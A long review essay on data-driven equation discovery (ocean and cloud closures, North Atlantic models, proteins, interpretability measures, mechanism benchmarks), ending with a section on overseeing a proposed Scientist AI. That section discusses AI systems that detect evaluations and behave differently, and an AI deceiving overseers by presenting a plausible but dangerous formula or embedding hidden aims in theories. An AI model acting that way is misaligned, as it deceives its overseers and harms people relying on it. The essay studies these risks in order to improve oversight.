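In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of Ocean Mesoscale Closures*, Zanna and Bolton (2020) simulated an idealised ocean basin with cells 3.75 kilometres wide, averaged the results onto a 30-kilometre grid, and calculated what the averaging had left out. To find a closure, they ran a sparse regression similar to SINDy on a library of products of velocity gradients. One term explained about 20% of the variance, three explained just over half, and nine would have explained up to 80%, but they kept only three. They also trained a neural network on the same data. Both closures improved a coarse ocean model, but the network was more stable and reproduced the detailed simulation better.

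Jakhar, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Closed-form Equations for Subgrid-scale Closures from High-fidelity Data*, found out what was wrong with the equation by repeating the search on other two-dimensional flows with a larger library. The search kept returning the same structure, the two-dimensional version of the formula above, which theorists had derived in the 1970s. The stresses it predicted had a correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, but simulations that used it became unstable.

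The reason is that in two dimensions the formula moves no energy between the eddies and the larger flow. If a current stretches the water east to west at a rate a and squeezes it north to south at the same rate, the formula gives a stress of a²Δ²/12 in both directions. The large flow then gains as much energy along one direction as it loses along the other, and the same cancellation happens in every two-dimensional flow. Real eddies drain energy from the large flow in some places and return it in others.

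### What the Chicago group added

Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh (2025), in *An Analytical and AI-discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-scale Closure*, ran the search again with 930 candidate terms, and the paper appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in February 2026. When they scored candidates only on how well they reproduced the stress, the elbow of the accuracy curve fell on the old formula once more. They then also scored how well each candidate reproduced the energy transfer, in both directions. The elbow moved to a longer formula, which in one dimension reads

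$$\tau \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{12}\left(\frac{du}{dx}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{12}\right)^2\left(\frac{d^2u}{dx^2}\right)^2$$

The new term is the next one in the Taylor expansion that produces the old formula. It was already in the library when scoring on stress alone failed to select it, so the improvement came from knowing which quantity to score. University of Chicago's *Scientists pair AI and human knowledge to tackle notoriously difficult physics question* (2026) quotes Hassanzadeh, the senior researcher, as saying that "just throwing data at an algorithm may not be enough."

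The longer formula's stresses had a correlation of about 0.99 with the true ones, whereas the standard closures, which treat eddies as extra friction, usually stay below 0.5. It reproduced about 62% of the energy transfer. Adding a third term raised this to 78% but made no difference when the formula was used in simulations. Simulations using the formula stayed stable and produced extreme vortices about as often as the detailed ones did, which the friction closures failed to do in the harder cases. The formula has no constants to tune, because its coefficients depend only on Δ.

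These results cover only two-dimensional flow, and the simulations are stable only if the grid is fine enough to capture 80% of the enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid swirls. Jakhar and colleagues compared the formula only with other formulas, not with a neural network, so their study does not measure how much accuracy is lost by using a readable formula. But it shows that much of the 2020 equation's apparent loss of accuracy came from a missing term.

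Ocean modellers have meanwhile made the 2020 equation usable in other ways. Zanna, in *Data-driven equation discovery ocean model*, reports that a version in the ocean model MOM6 reduced errors in the average currents and their energy. Shi, Perezhogin and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Data-Driven Eddy Parameterization on Climate State*, put it into a coupled model of ocean and atmosphere, on an imaginary planet with one strip of land from pole to pole. Over 40 simulated years the ocean's kinetic energy rose by about 13% and currents carried more heat towards the poles, but an imaginary planet has no observations to show whether this was an improvement. To keep the model stable and strengthen the return of energy, Shi and colleagues added two filters, a separate friction term and a multiplier set to 2, so the closure that runs is a good deal longer than the equation.

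### Clouds: eleven numbers against ten thousand

A climate model with cells 80 kilometres wide needs to know what fraction of each cell is cloudy to work out how much sunlight the clouds reflect. In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023) compared many ways of estimating this fraction, using data from global simulations with cells about 2.5 kilometres wide, which are fine enough to simulate storms directly. They used neural networks to rank 24 inputs and gave PySR the best five: relative humidity, cloud water, cloud ice, temperature, and the rate at which humidity changes with height. PySR produced about 600 equations, and they kept those that fitted well, made sense to them and met most of seven physical requirements, such as that cloud cover should not fall as humidity rises.

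| Model | Inputs | Adjustable numbers | Typical error (percentage points of cloud cover) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 10 | about 12 | 15.8 |
| Polynomial | 10 terms | about 12 | 13.8 |
| PySR equation | 5 | 11 | 10.2 |
| Neural network | 5 | roughly 1,000 | 8.1 |
| Neural network | 10 | roughly 10,000 | 5.9 |
| Neural network | 24 | roughly 10,000 | 5.5 |

(The typical errors are square roots of mean squared errors, and the network sizes are estimates from the number and width of their layers.)

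The equation and the five-input network use the same information, so the gap between 10.2 and 8.1 comes from the equation's short form. The further drop to 5.5 comes from giving the largest network more inputs than the five or six PySR can use. The equation leaves about 6% of the variance unexplained, the five-input network 4% and the largest network 2%. About half of the equation's total loss of accuracy therefore comes from its form and half from the restriction on inputs. Grundner and colleagues also tried a separate equation for each of four cloud types, which tripled the number of constants to 33 and slightly increased the overall error.

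With rounded constants, and leaving out the term for how humidity changes with height, the chosen equation is

$$C \approx 0.44 + 1.16\,h + 2.03\,h^2 - 0.0145\,t + 0.00066\,t^2 h - \frac{1}{q_c/1.16 + q_i/0.31 + 1.06}$$

where C is the cloudy fraction, h is relative humidity minus 0.60, t is temperature minus 257 kelvin, and q_c and q_i are milligrams of cloud water and cloud ice per kilogram of air. At 257 kelvin and 80% humidity, 10 milligrams of water give a cloud cover of 65% and 1 milligram gives 23%. Ten milligrams of ice give 72%, because ice counts almost four times as much as water.

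The equation's form made one fault easy to find and repair. At average temperatures and below about 32% humidity, it predicts that cloud cover rises as the air gets drier. The team found the exact boundary by setting a derivative to zero and added a rule that affects about 1% of cases. The 24-input network makes the same kind of mistake above 95% humidity, and the team says a similar repair would be difficult.

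They then moved the models to ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a forecasting model with observations. None worked without retuning. After retuning on a single column of air at a single moment, the PySR equation had a typical error of 12.2 points and the best networks 14.1. With a year of data from that column, the networks were more accurate, and with plenty of data the models ranked exactly as they had on the simulations. The equation's advantage was that it needed far less new data, which makes sense because it has 11 numbers to adjust rather than thousands.

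### Three equations for the North Atlantic

The closures describe small pieces of the climate, but Nicoll, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *New insights into decadal climate variability in the North Atlantic*, used SINDy to describe a whole ocean basin. Their data, from 1950 to 2022, had three numbers per month: an index of sea surface temperature (A), the difference in air pressure between the Azores and Iceland (N), and rainfall (P). Each of the three equations had a library of ten terms, so the largest possible model had 30. The search produced 344 different candidates.

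The elbow of the accuracy curve was at ten terms, where the first equation is only

$$\tau\frac{dA}{dt} = -1.61\,N - 1.63\,NP$$

with τ equal to ten years. But when the researchers ran the ten-term model forward, it settled to a constant state and stayed there. A model with 16 terms repeated the same cycle forever. Only models with at least 21 terms kept varying irregularly, as the real ocean does, and the team chose one with 26. In this case a short equation cost little accuracy from one month to the next, but it got the long-run behaviour completely wrong.

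In MacLeod's *Using AI-Discovered Equations to Study Climate Variability* (2026), an Oxford announcement, Nicoll calls the result "a small set of equations that we can actually read and interpret." That description is generous, because the model keeps 26 of its 30 possible terms. The equations fit on three lines, but each has eight or nine terms that partly offset one another.

The team tested the equations on records from 1900 to 1939. For forecasts one year ahead, the correlation with the record was 0.93 for sea temperature, 0.52 for air pressure and 0.70 for rainfall, no better than persistence, the assumption that the present state will continue. Sea temperature forecasts had skill up to a decade ahead. Both referees of the 2025 preprint, also titled *New insights into decadal climate variability in the North Atlantic*, suggested a comparison with a simple linear model, which Nicoll and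 colleagues left for later. MacLeod writes that the early records "played no part" in building the equations. This is true of the coefficients, but the team also judged which models varied realistically by comparing them with observations from 1900 to 2022, so the test years had a small influence on the choice of model.

The most interesting claim is that rainfall links the ocean and the atmosphere, because the products AP and NP appeared in nearly all the candidates. But the rainfall data are weak. They come from ERA5, which used no rainfall measurements before 2010 and whose monthly values have a correlation of only 0.4 with a record based on satellites and rain gauges. The products may therefore partly describe the forecasting model behind ERA5. The equations also produce a 20-year cycle in all three quantities. This is better evidence that they capture something real, because earlier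 studies had also found the cycle and the team fitted only month-to-month changes. In a conference abstract, Nicoll and colleagues add that rainfall in the equations is more predictable when the North Atlantic is warm, and that full-scale forecasting models show a similar pattern.

### Proteins: high accuracy without a formula

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and most chains fold into a particular three-dimensional shape. Predicting that shape from the sequence of amino acids was an open problem for half a century. Every two years, researchers compete in CASP to predict recently measured shapes that the organisers hold back. In the 2020 round, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a neural network with about 93 million adjustable numbers, had a median error of about 1 ångström for the protein's backbone, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry. By the 2024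 round, the assessors considered folding nearly solved for single domains, the compact units of a protein, because for each target at least one entrant had predicted the overall fold correctly. Irregular regions and shapes that change when proteins bind to one another remained difficult.

Nobody has a short formula that predicts a protein's shape. The underlying principle is simple, since a protein usually settles into a shape with low free energy, but calculating that shape takes an enormous simulation even for a small protein. The equations for turbulence also fit on one line but take too long to solve. A short underlying law therefore doesn't guarantee a short formula for the answer people want.

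Short equations can predict some properties of proteins. A compactly folded protein with n amino acids has a radius of roughly 2.2 × n^0.38 ångströms, whatever its sequence, where the radius is the root mean square distance of its atoms from the centre. A chain of 150 amino acids therefore has a radius of about 15 ångströms. The equation does not predict the protein's shape.

### Does every domain have a compact law?

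In 2009 Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, all then at Google, argued that fields such as language may never have theories as elegant as those of physics. They advised researchers to accept complexity and rely on large amounts of data. AlphaFold is probably the best evidence for this view in the natural sciences. If they are right, readable models in such fields will always predict less accurately than complex ones.

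Physicists have good reason to expect short laws in many places, because most details usually do not matter. The pressure of a gas depends on its temperature and density and hardly at all on where each molecule is. A theory that leaves out such details is called an effective theory, and the Chicago closure shows why it can be short. For a wave in the current ten times as long as the filter width Δ, the second term of the formula is only 1.6% as large as the first. For a wave twice as long as Δ, it is 41% as large, and the series is no longer usefully short. So the equation is compact when there is a wide gap between the simulated scales and the scales left out. A folding protein has no such gap, because contacts between amino acids far apart on the chain help determine its whole shape.

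Simple models also match complex ones more often than people expect. Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 medical prediction studies in 2019 and found that, in the fairest comparisons, machine learning was on average no better than logistic regression, which is a simple formula. Operon's accuracy on SRBench's problems without a known formula also supports this. But both results come from tables whose columns are already meaningful quantities, such as a patient's age. They are weak evidence about images or amino acid sequences, where a model has to work out the meaningful quantities itself.

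The two sides therefore disagree less about any one data set than about what to conclude when a search for a formula fails. Nobody can settle this by proof in general, because no procedure can calculate the length of the shortest program that reproduces a given set of data. Some observations would still shift the odds:

| Test | Suggests an undiscovered law | Suggests no compact law |
|---|---|---|
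| Allow longer and longer formulas | Error drops suddenly at some length | Error falls slowly over thousands of constants |
| Force a network to pass its inputs through a few internal variables | Accuracy survives | Accuracy falls steadily as the number of variables shrinks |
| Move a network to unfamiliar cases | It works after little or no retraining | It needs many examples close to each new case |
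| Repeat the search on mock data with a known law, as Desmond's group did for galaxies | The search misses that law too, so one could still exist | The search finds that law but nothing in the real data |

Researchers should first train a network on the same inputs, since its accuracy is a rough ceiling for a formula's. If the formula already matches the network, there may be nothing left to find. For clouds, the network is more accurate, but the error falls gradually as models grow from 11 constants to thousands, so a much better equation of similar length in those five inputs seems unlikely. Different inputs could change that, as the third variable did for the cylinder wake.

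The evidence on proteins is mixed but leans against a compact law. AlphaFold 2 becomes much less accurate when fewer than about 30 related sequences are available, so it relies partly on each protein family's evolutionary record and not only on a general rule of folding. But thousands of different sequences fold into nearly the same shape, so many details of a sequence evidently do not affect the shape. A small network that predicted the shapes of proteins with no known relatives would be a strong sign that a shorter theory exists.

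## When a scientist can read a discovered formula

Nicoll described a 26-term model of the North Atlantic as equations that people can read, and a physicist would say the same of Newton's law of gravitation, but the law is far easier to read. Researchers who call a formula interpretable may mean any of five things:

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Short | The formula has few parts in total |
| Sparse | It uses few of the terms that the method could have used |
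| Meaningful | Each variable and constant stands for something a scientist can name, and the units balance |
| Mechanistic | It names the parts and causes that produce the regularity |
| Understandable | A scientist can see its consequences without calculating them |

The philosopher of science Henk de Regt considers a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, if a gas consists of moving molecules, heating it in a closed box makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure must rise. Nobody has to solve an equation to see this. Whether a formula passes this test depends on the reader's skills, so the same formula can be intelligible to a cosmologist and opaque to a biologist.

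The formula 2.006√L for a pendulum's period is short, and anyone can see from it that longer pendulums swing more slowly. The constant is harder to interpret. Its units are seconds per square root of a metre, but a fitted constant can take whatever units balance the equation, so the units are weak evidence that it has a physical meaning. Someone who recognises 2.006 as 2π/√g can also predict that the pendulum would swing more slowly on the moon.

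### Four hard examples

The seventh-ranked formula for galaxies in Desmond's search has nine nodes and two constants that nobody has explained:

$$g_{\text{obs}} = \left(\frac{1.87^{x}}{x}\right)^{-0.52} + x$$

Few people could say what this predicts by looking at it. The same formula, rearranged, is

$$g_{\text{obs}} = x + x^{0.52}\,e^{-x/3.07}$$

Here x is the acceleration that the visible matter should cause, so the second term is an extra pull. In very weak gravity the extra pull is close to √x, and in strong gravity it shrinks towards zero, leaving Newton's law. The rearranged formula has ten nodes, so a complexity count ranks the harder-to-read version as simpler. Neither version explains the exponent 0.52, the scale 3.07 or the cause of the extra pull.

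A sparse differential equation can still be long. The library in the Lorenz experiment allowed 168 coefficients, so a model that kept forty would have set about three-quarters of them to zero. A scientist can read each term of a long sum and still not see what the whole sum does, because the terms can offset one another. For example, if y always stays close to x, then 5x − 4.9y is about 0.1x, which is not apparent from either coefficient alone.

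A short equation can still be hard to interpret if a neural network invented its variables. Suppose a network compresses video of a machine into one number z and finds that dz/dt = −0.5z. Anyone who knows some calculus can see that z will decay toward zero, but they cannot say what will happen to the machine without knowing what z measures. If someone plots z against known quantities and finds that it is the machine's energy, the same equation becomes readable.

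An eighty-line program can describe a possible mechanism for how an animal learns, but it is too long to take in easily at once. A reader may follow every line and still not know what the program does over a series of a hundred choices. Kasenberg's team came to understand their programs more by experimenting on them than by reading them.

The table compares these examples with some earlier cases. The entries are judgments. A dash means the method had no fixed list of terms, so sparsity does not apply.

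| Formula or program | Short | Sparse | Meaningful | Mechanistic | Understandable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's law of gravitation | yes | – | yes | yes, for orbits | yes |
| Stretched exponential for neurons | yes | – | mostly | no | yes |
| Nine-node galaxy formula | yes | – | partly | no | after rearranging |
| Cloud cover equation | fairly | – | partly, with 11 fitted numbers | no | partly |
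| Forty-term differential equation | no | yes, if the library is large | depends on the variables | rarely | hardly |
| Short equation in a network's variables | yes | yes | no | no | only for those variables |
| Eighty-line program | no | – | if the names are right | proposes one | after experiments on it |

### A law and the mechanism behind it

Many scientists want a mechanism more than a formula. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) sampled papers from high-impact journals and found that 70.2% aimed to explain or establish a mechanism. In one example, a catalyst slows down over time. A curve fitted to the slowdown is a law, while the idea that molecules gradually block the catalyst's active sites is a mechanism.

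*From Observation to Insight* (2026) instead defines a mechanism as entities together with the transformation that acts on them, and counts scientific laws as mechanisms of exceptionally broad scope. Counting laws as mechanisms works for Newton's law, which contains the masses that cause the motion, but less well for Kepler's laws, which describe orbits without giving a cause.

A correct law often leaves the mechanism open. Suppose the force between two bodies is s₁s₂/r², where s is a property that nobody can observe directly. Measurements of one pair might give 6/r², and more data on that pair would not show whether the 6 is 2 × 3 or 1 × 6. Measuring a third body with each of the first two would settle it. If the three products are 6, 10 and 15, the values are 2, 3 and 5 (or all three are negative). *LLM-IDEA* (2026) describes test problems built on this principle. An agent gets data from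 a single configuration in one version, and from several systems with the same law but different hidden values in the other. A numerical check determines in advance whether the data can distinguish between possible hidden values.

McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that this problem is normal when machine learning works from many indirect measurements. Incompatible mechanisms then produce essentially the same relationships within the range of the data, so neither accurate predictions nor a coherent explanation is enough to show that a mechanism is correct. In SysBio-SR, for example, two methods predicted the behaviour of one reaction network model perfectly but disagreed about its reactions.

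### MechBench

Zihan Yu and colleagues at Tsinghua University measured the gap between laws and mechanisms in *MechBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can discover mechanisms "beyond phenomenal laws". According to 机器之心, they altered 16 families of known mechanisms from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science in scientifically sensible ways, so that an agent could not rely on recalling textbook answers. This produced 512 problems, plus a core set of 80 for closer analysis.

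For each problem, the team removed the mechanism's internal variables and gave the agent only the observable data and some scientific background. The agent had to return both the law and the hidden mechanism. The team checked the mechanism by testing whether it gave correct values for internal quantities that the law leaves undetermined. For instance, Kepler's law relates a planet's period to its distance from the sun, while Newton's mechanism also gives the planet's inward acceleration. The team also searched for rival mechanisms that would produce the same observations and discarded any problem that had one, because answers to it could not be marked wrong fairly.

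The agents ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. These are the results on the core set:

| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Found the law | 35.00% | 72.50% |
| Found the mechanism | 13.75% | 47.50% |
| Missed the mechanism after finding the right law | 64.29% | 43.10% |
| Found the mechanism when given the right law | 45.00% | not given |

GPT-5.6 Sol found 28 of the 80 laws and 11 of the mechanisms. Given the correct laws, it found 36 mechanisms, so much of its difficulty was in finding the law. But it still missed more than half of the mechanisms, which means that getting from a law to a mechanism is a separate difficulty. GPT-6 Astra did much better on both, though on problems with five alterations it found 50% of the laws and only 12.5% of the mechanisms.

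Scoring explains part of the gap, because an agent had to get the whole mechanism right and a mechanism has more parts than a law. The figures also come from the laboratory that built the benchmark.

Xie and colleagues test something close to de Regt's criterion, with a language model as the reader. They took mechanisms from 244 papers in 14 fields and used them to generate results for the conditions recorded in real data sets. An agent studies these results and explains them in its own words. A second language model, given only the explanation, predicts whether the result will rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changes.

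| Explanation given to the reader | Correct predictions, easy tasks | Correct predictions, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, with equations and numbers | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism, in words only | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Best agent (Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol) | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| Explanation of a different problem | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| No explanation | 16.7% | 16.8% |

A correct description in words, without equations, was enough to predict most of the consequences. The agents' explanations were much less useful, partly because runs that produced no valid answer scored the same as no explanation. On a subset of 40 tasks, giving the agents a summary of the patterns in the data raised their scores by 10 points, so they had been overlooking some of the evidence.

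*EurekaBench* (2026) reports a similar split in long research tasks. According to its abstract, AI agents surpassed human scientists at prediction, but according to a figure caption, the strongest agents only approached them. The agents scored far lower on whether their mechanisms led to scientific insights.

### What people do with a readable model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online in the United States estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data.

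The model was a weighted sum, presented in four versions. It used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people saw either the prediction with the weights or the prediction alone. All four versions made the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation. In the first experiment, about 250 people saw each version, and another group had no model.

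For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, by a wide margin (p < 0.001). But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box (p = 0.5). This made their estimates less accurate, because people who adjusted the model's predictions usually made them worse.

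The last two apartments were traps. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. One might expect people who could see that weight to notice the problem. They corrected the price less than people who saw a black box did:

| Experiment | People | What changed | Did seeing the weights make people worse at correcting the mistake? |
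|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Yes (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning on unusual apartments | Yes without the warning (p < 0.001), no with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distracted people from the odd layout of the apartment. In the fourth experiment, a one-line warning removed the disadvantage, which supports this explanation. In a later analysis of the first two experiments, they found that showing all eight weights gave the worst results on every measure for ordinary apartments, including how well people could guess the model's predictions.

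These results seem to conflict with the example of the physicist who can dismiss T = L + 1.00 in a few seconds. The difference is probably that the physicist is examining the formula, while the participants were pricing apartments one after another with a formula on the screen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the trap by reading the model. They could see from the bathroom weight where it would fail, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. The readable model helped people who were looking for its faults and had time to find them.

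The participants were not scientists, and a list of weights for apartments differs from a law of nature. Experiments in which scientists read discovered formulas from their own fields seem rare, so the evidence on how well scientists can read them comes mostly from researchers' reports on their own formulas.

### Which complexity measures track legibility

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, asked which features of a formula make it hard to read. They generated 1,000 random formulas and put questions about them to 334 people, including students, university staff and users of Reddit and Twitter, who gave 2,672 answers. Some questions asked for a value, such as the output of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28 (about −41). Others asked how a formula behaves, for example whether it stays within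 limits as x varies. The readability score was the share of correct answers multiplied by how confident people were. The best linear fit, in percent, was

$$79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_f - 4.5\,n_c$$

where ℓ is the number of parts, n_o the number of operations, n_f the number of operations beyond ordinary arithmetic, such as sines and roots, and n_c the number of times one of these sits directly inside another.

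| Formula | Parts | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ + x₃ | 5 | 77.1 |
| sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) | 5 | 69.8 |
| sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)) | 5 | 65.3 |
| Sums and products of 11 variables | 21 | 69.9 |

The three five-part formulas have the same node count but quite different scores. Adding one more variable with a plus sign lowers the score by 0.9 points, wrapping an expression in a sine lowers it by 4.1, and wrapping a sine in another sine lowers it by 8.6.

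The fit explains only about half of the variation in the answers and rests on 73 data points. It probably understates the effect of length, because the survey contained few long formulas. A sum of 21 parts is unlikely to be as easy to read as sin(x₁) + sin(x₂). The variables also had no meaning, so the survey measured how well people read mathematics, not science.

Virgolin and colleagues then used the score in place of length in a genetic programming search. The search found longer formulas with fewer nested functions, which predicted new data better on most test problems. The researchers judged by eye that the formulas were easier to read, but did not go back to people to check.

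Node count is therefore a rough guide to readability at best. It separates a law from a page of algebra, but among formulas of similar length, nesting matters more. The number of terms also matters, since people could guess the predictions of a model with two visible weights far better than those of a model with eight. Sparsity is hard to judge without knowing the library's size, because 26 terms may be most of the library, as in the North Atlantic model, or a small part of it.

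Description length is a poor guide to legibility because a precisely measured constant increases it, even if the constant turns out to be 2π/√g, which is easy to explain. Halstead effort tracked which programs Kasenberg's team could follow, but it doesn't account for how clear the variable names are.

None of these measures shows whether the variables mean anything. A scientist choosing a formula from a Pareto front could penalize nested functions and constants that nobody can identify, but would still have to find out what a variable such as z stands for.

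## Whether explicit theories make a scientific AI easier to trust and oversee

Scientists may want readable formulas to understand pendulums or clouds, but some AI safety researchers want readable theories so that people can check what a powerful AI system has concluded before acting on it. The main such plan is the Scientist AI of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who founded the research organisation LawZero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as an alternative to AI agents, which pursue goals and may deceive people. A Scientist AI would only explain and predict. Its world model would generate theories that explain the data, and its inference machine, a neural network, would use them to answer questions with probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026)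 revises the design and adds a mathematical safety argument.

Explicit theories make such a system easier to oversee if four things are true:

- Anyone can test a written theory without trusting its author.
- Testing a theory is cheaper than discovering it.
- A reader can spot errors and hidden aims in a theory.
- The system really uses the theory to make its predictions.

### Anyone can test a written theory without trusting its author

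A formula gives the same output for the same inputs whether or not it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some AI models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, so a deceptive system could pass its safety tests and misbehave later. A formula that the system had written down could not change in this way. A physicist can also reject a formula such as T = L + 1.00 without knowing who proposed it.

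However, the system can still choose which formula people see. Suppose an enzyme clears a drug from the blood and can remove at most 10 milligrams per litre an hour. The available readings stop at a level of 2, and each measured rate may be off by 0.05. Two laws then fit equally well:

| Drug level x (mg per litre) | Removed per hour, true law 10x/(20 + x) | Removed per hour, proportional law 0.46x |
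|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 40 | 6.7 | 18.4 |

Suppose a doctor is considering a drip that adds 12 milligrams per litre every hour, and a level of 40 is dangerous. The proportional law predicts that the level will settle at 26, but under the true law it never settles and passes 40 in under six hours. A system trying to harm the patient could present the proportional law, and so could an honest system that favoured short formulas. In both cases, the law would pass every test on the existing data.

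Bengio and colleagues want the system to avoid this choice by averaging over all plausible theories, weighting each by its probability given the data. They point out that ordinary training does not do this, because it does not penalize a network for putting all the probability on one of several equally good explanations. If the two drug laws were equally probable, the averaged chance of a dangerous level would be about 50%, too high for any doctor to start the drip.

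Reporting the whole posterior, as Guimerà's program does for formulas, therefore answers the worry about selection well, but the result depends on the prior. Under the score that Desmond's group uses, the true drug law takes 8 more nats to write down than the proportional one, even without counting its extra constant. The proportional law would then be almost 3,000 times as probable, and the estimated chance of a dangerous level would fall to about 0.03%. A Scientist AI should do better, because its data would include what biologists already know about enzymes.

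The posterior also covers only the theories the system has found. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to mapping the world's mountains with only an altimeter, a method that can't confirm every peak has been found. They suggest having the system evaluate every existing human theory, so that it at least misses none of those.

New measurements are a stronger check. Bengio and colleagues describe how a Scientist AI could choose them. It samples a candidate experiment, a theory, and the outcome the theory predicts, then estimates how much that outcome would reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. If the two drug laws start out equally probable, another reading at a level of 1 would reduce the uncertainty by about 0.02 bits, while a reading at 10 would reduce it by almost the full bit needed to settle the question. Human scientists would then run the experiment. They could also find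 the informative reading without AI, but only if they had seen both formulas.

### Testing a theory is cheaper than discovering it

An explicit formula is often much easier to check than to find. PySR tested more than 100 million formulas to recover Newton's law of gravitation, but a student can check that law against an orbit in minutes. AI-Hilbert's certificates are even easier to check.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a description of how the world works is generally much shorter than a procedure for answering questions about it, so a system needs relatively little data to find the description. They give the example of Go, whose rules fit on one page of code, although no computer can play it perfectly and strong play takes a large neural network.

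A short theory can be hard to test because its predictions can be hard to work out. Bengio and colleagues give the example of quantum physics, whose equations are too hard to solve directly for large molecules. They expect a Scientist AI to favour theories whose predictions are easier to compute, because its network would estimate the predictions of other theories badly and so underrate those theories. For a large molecule, it would use approximate rules from chemistry. People could test those rules more easily, but they would also have to find out where the rules stop working.

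Getting the data to test a formula can be harder than calculating its predictions. Testing one term of IGSR's formula for the pausing enzyme required a laboratory experiment on cancer cells, and Desmond's group doubts that more galaxy measurements of the same sort would settle the case for MOND. Testing is easy when the predictions are easy to calculate and the right data already exist, but a scientific AI would be most useful in fields where neither is true.

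### A reader can spot errors and hidden aims

Readers do find errors in formulas, as Grundner's group did in its cloud equation.

Bengio and colleagues consider whether a theory could explain the data while also containing hidden instructions that serve some goal. They think this is unlikely because such a theory would be longer, and each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability. Ten bits of hidden instructions would make it 1,024 times less probable. The instructions would probably also make the theory's predictions worse, since they would use some of the system's limited computing power. They add that this threat needs more research.

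The penalty for ten unwanted bits, a factor of 1,024, is small compared with the difference data can make. The best formula for the galaxies beat the standard MOND formula by 58 nats, or 84 bits, so the search could easily select a theory with ten unwanted bits that fitted slightly better than its rivals. The penalty works only if the search has also found a theory without those bits that fits equally well.

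An AI system's theory may not reveal a hidden aim. Someone who studies 0.46x will find nothing suspicious, because it is a short and reasonable law for a drug at low levels. If a system had chosen it to harm the patient, the evidence would be in the formulas it left out. Reading formulas therefore helps people catch strange ones more than misleading ones.

Being able to read a theory can also lead people to trust it too much, as seeing a model's weights did in some of the apartment experiments. Bengio plans to use a Scientist AI first as a guardrail that estimates whether an AI agent's next action would cause harm. Someone who reviews hundreds of these estimates a day is in a similar position to the participants who priced one apartment after another. Explicit theories would probably help an auditor who has a week to look for faults more than an operator who has ten seconds to review an estimate.

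### The system really uses the theory to make its predictions

In symbolic regression, the explicit formula itself makes the predictions. The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues described in 2025 would instead use an inference machine to produce its answers. They expect its theories to be readable because the system, like human scientists, favours theories that are compact and take little computation to use. But they concede that the answer to a particular question "will generally remain uninterpretable". They compare the system to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges by intuition where a splash will land. The system could generate short explanations to make a particular answer more accurate, and a user could ask for more and more detail.

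The inference machine would learn largely from data simulated with the system's own theories. The transformer that Vafa's group studied had learned in a similar way, and it predicted orbits well without using Newton's law. A Scientist AI would train on many kinds of question, including questions about forces, so it might not fail the same way. Still, the theory could be correct and the answers accurate without the answers coming from the theory. An overseer could compare the inference machine's answers with direct calculations from the theory, but only in cases simple enough to calculate.

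In fields without compact laws, there might be no readable theory to compare with. Bengio and colleagues let the world model use a specialised machine-learning predictor when it finds nothing shorter. For the shape of a protein, that predictor would probably be something like AlphaFold.

### Turning a trained network into code

Another way to make sure a system uses its theory is to extract the theory from the network and discard the network. Eric Michaud, Max Tegmark and colleagues automated this for small networks in *Opening the AI black box* (2024). Their program, MIPS, trains a network on a task and identifies the distinct states its memory passes through. It then uses symbolic regression to find rules for moving between the states, and writes these rules as Python code.

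For example, such code could add two binary numbers digit by digit. The program has to remember only the carry, c, which is 0 or 1, so its memory needs two states. If the next digits are a and b, the program writes down the remainder when a + b + c is divided by 2, then sets the new carry to 1 if the sum is at least 2 and to 0 otherwise. A programmer can check these two rules for numbers of any length, whereas tests of the network cover only the numbers tried.

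MIPS solved 32 of 62 small tasks of this general kind. GPT-4 solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 failed. Language models have improved much since then, so the comparison is a poor guide to today's models. More interestingly, MIPS learns from no human code, so it cannot succeed by reproducing a known program. Michaud and colleagues call their work a "modest first step", which is fair because the method works only if the network has learned something that a few states and short rules can express. Nobody has shown this for the large networks that raise the safety concerns.

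### From formulas to statements

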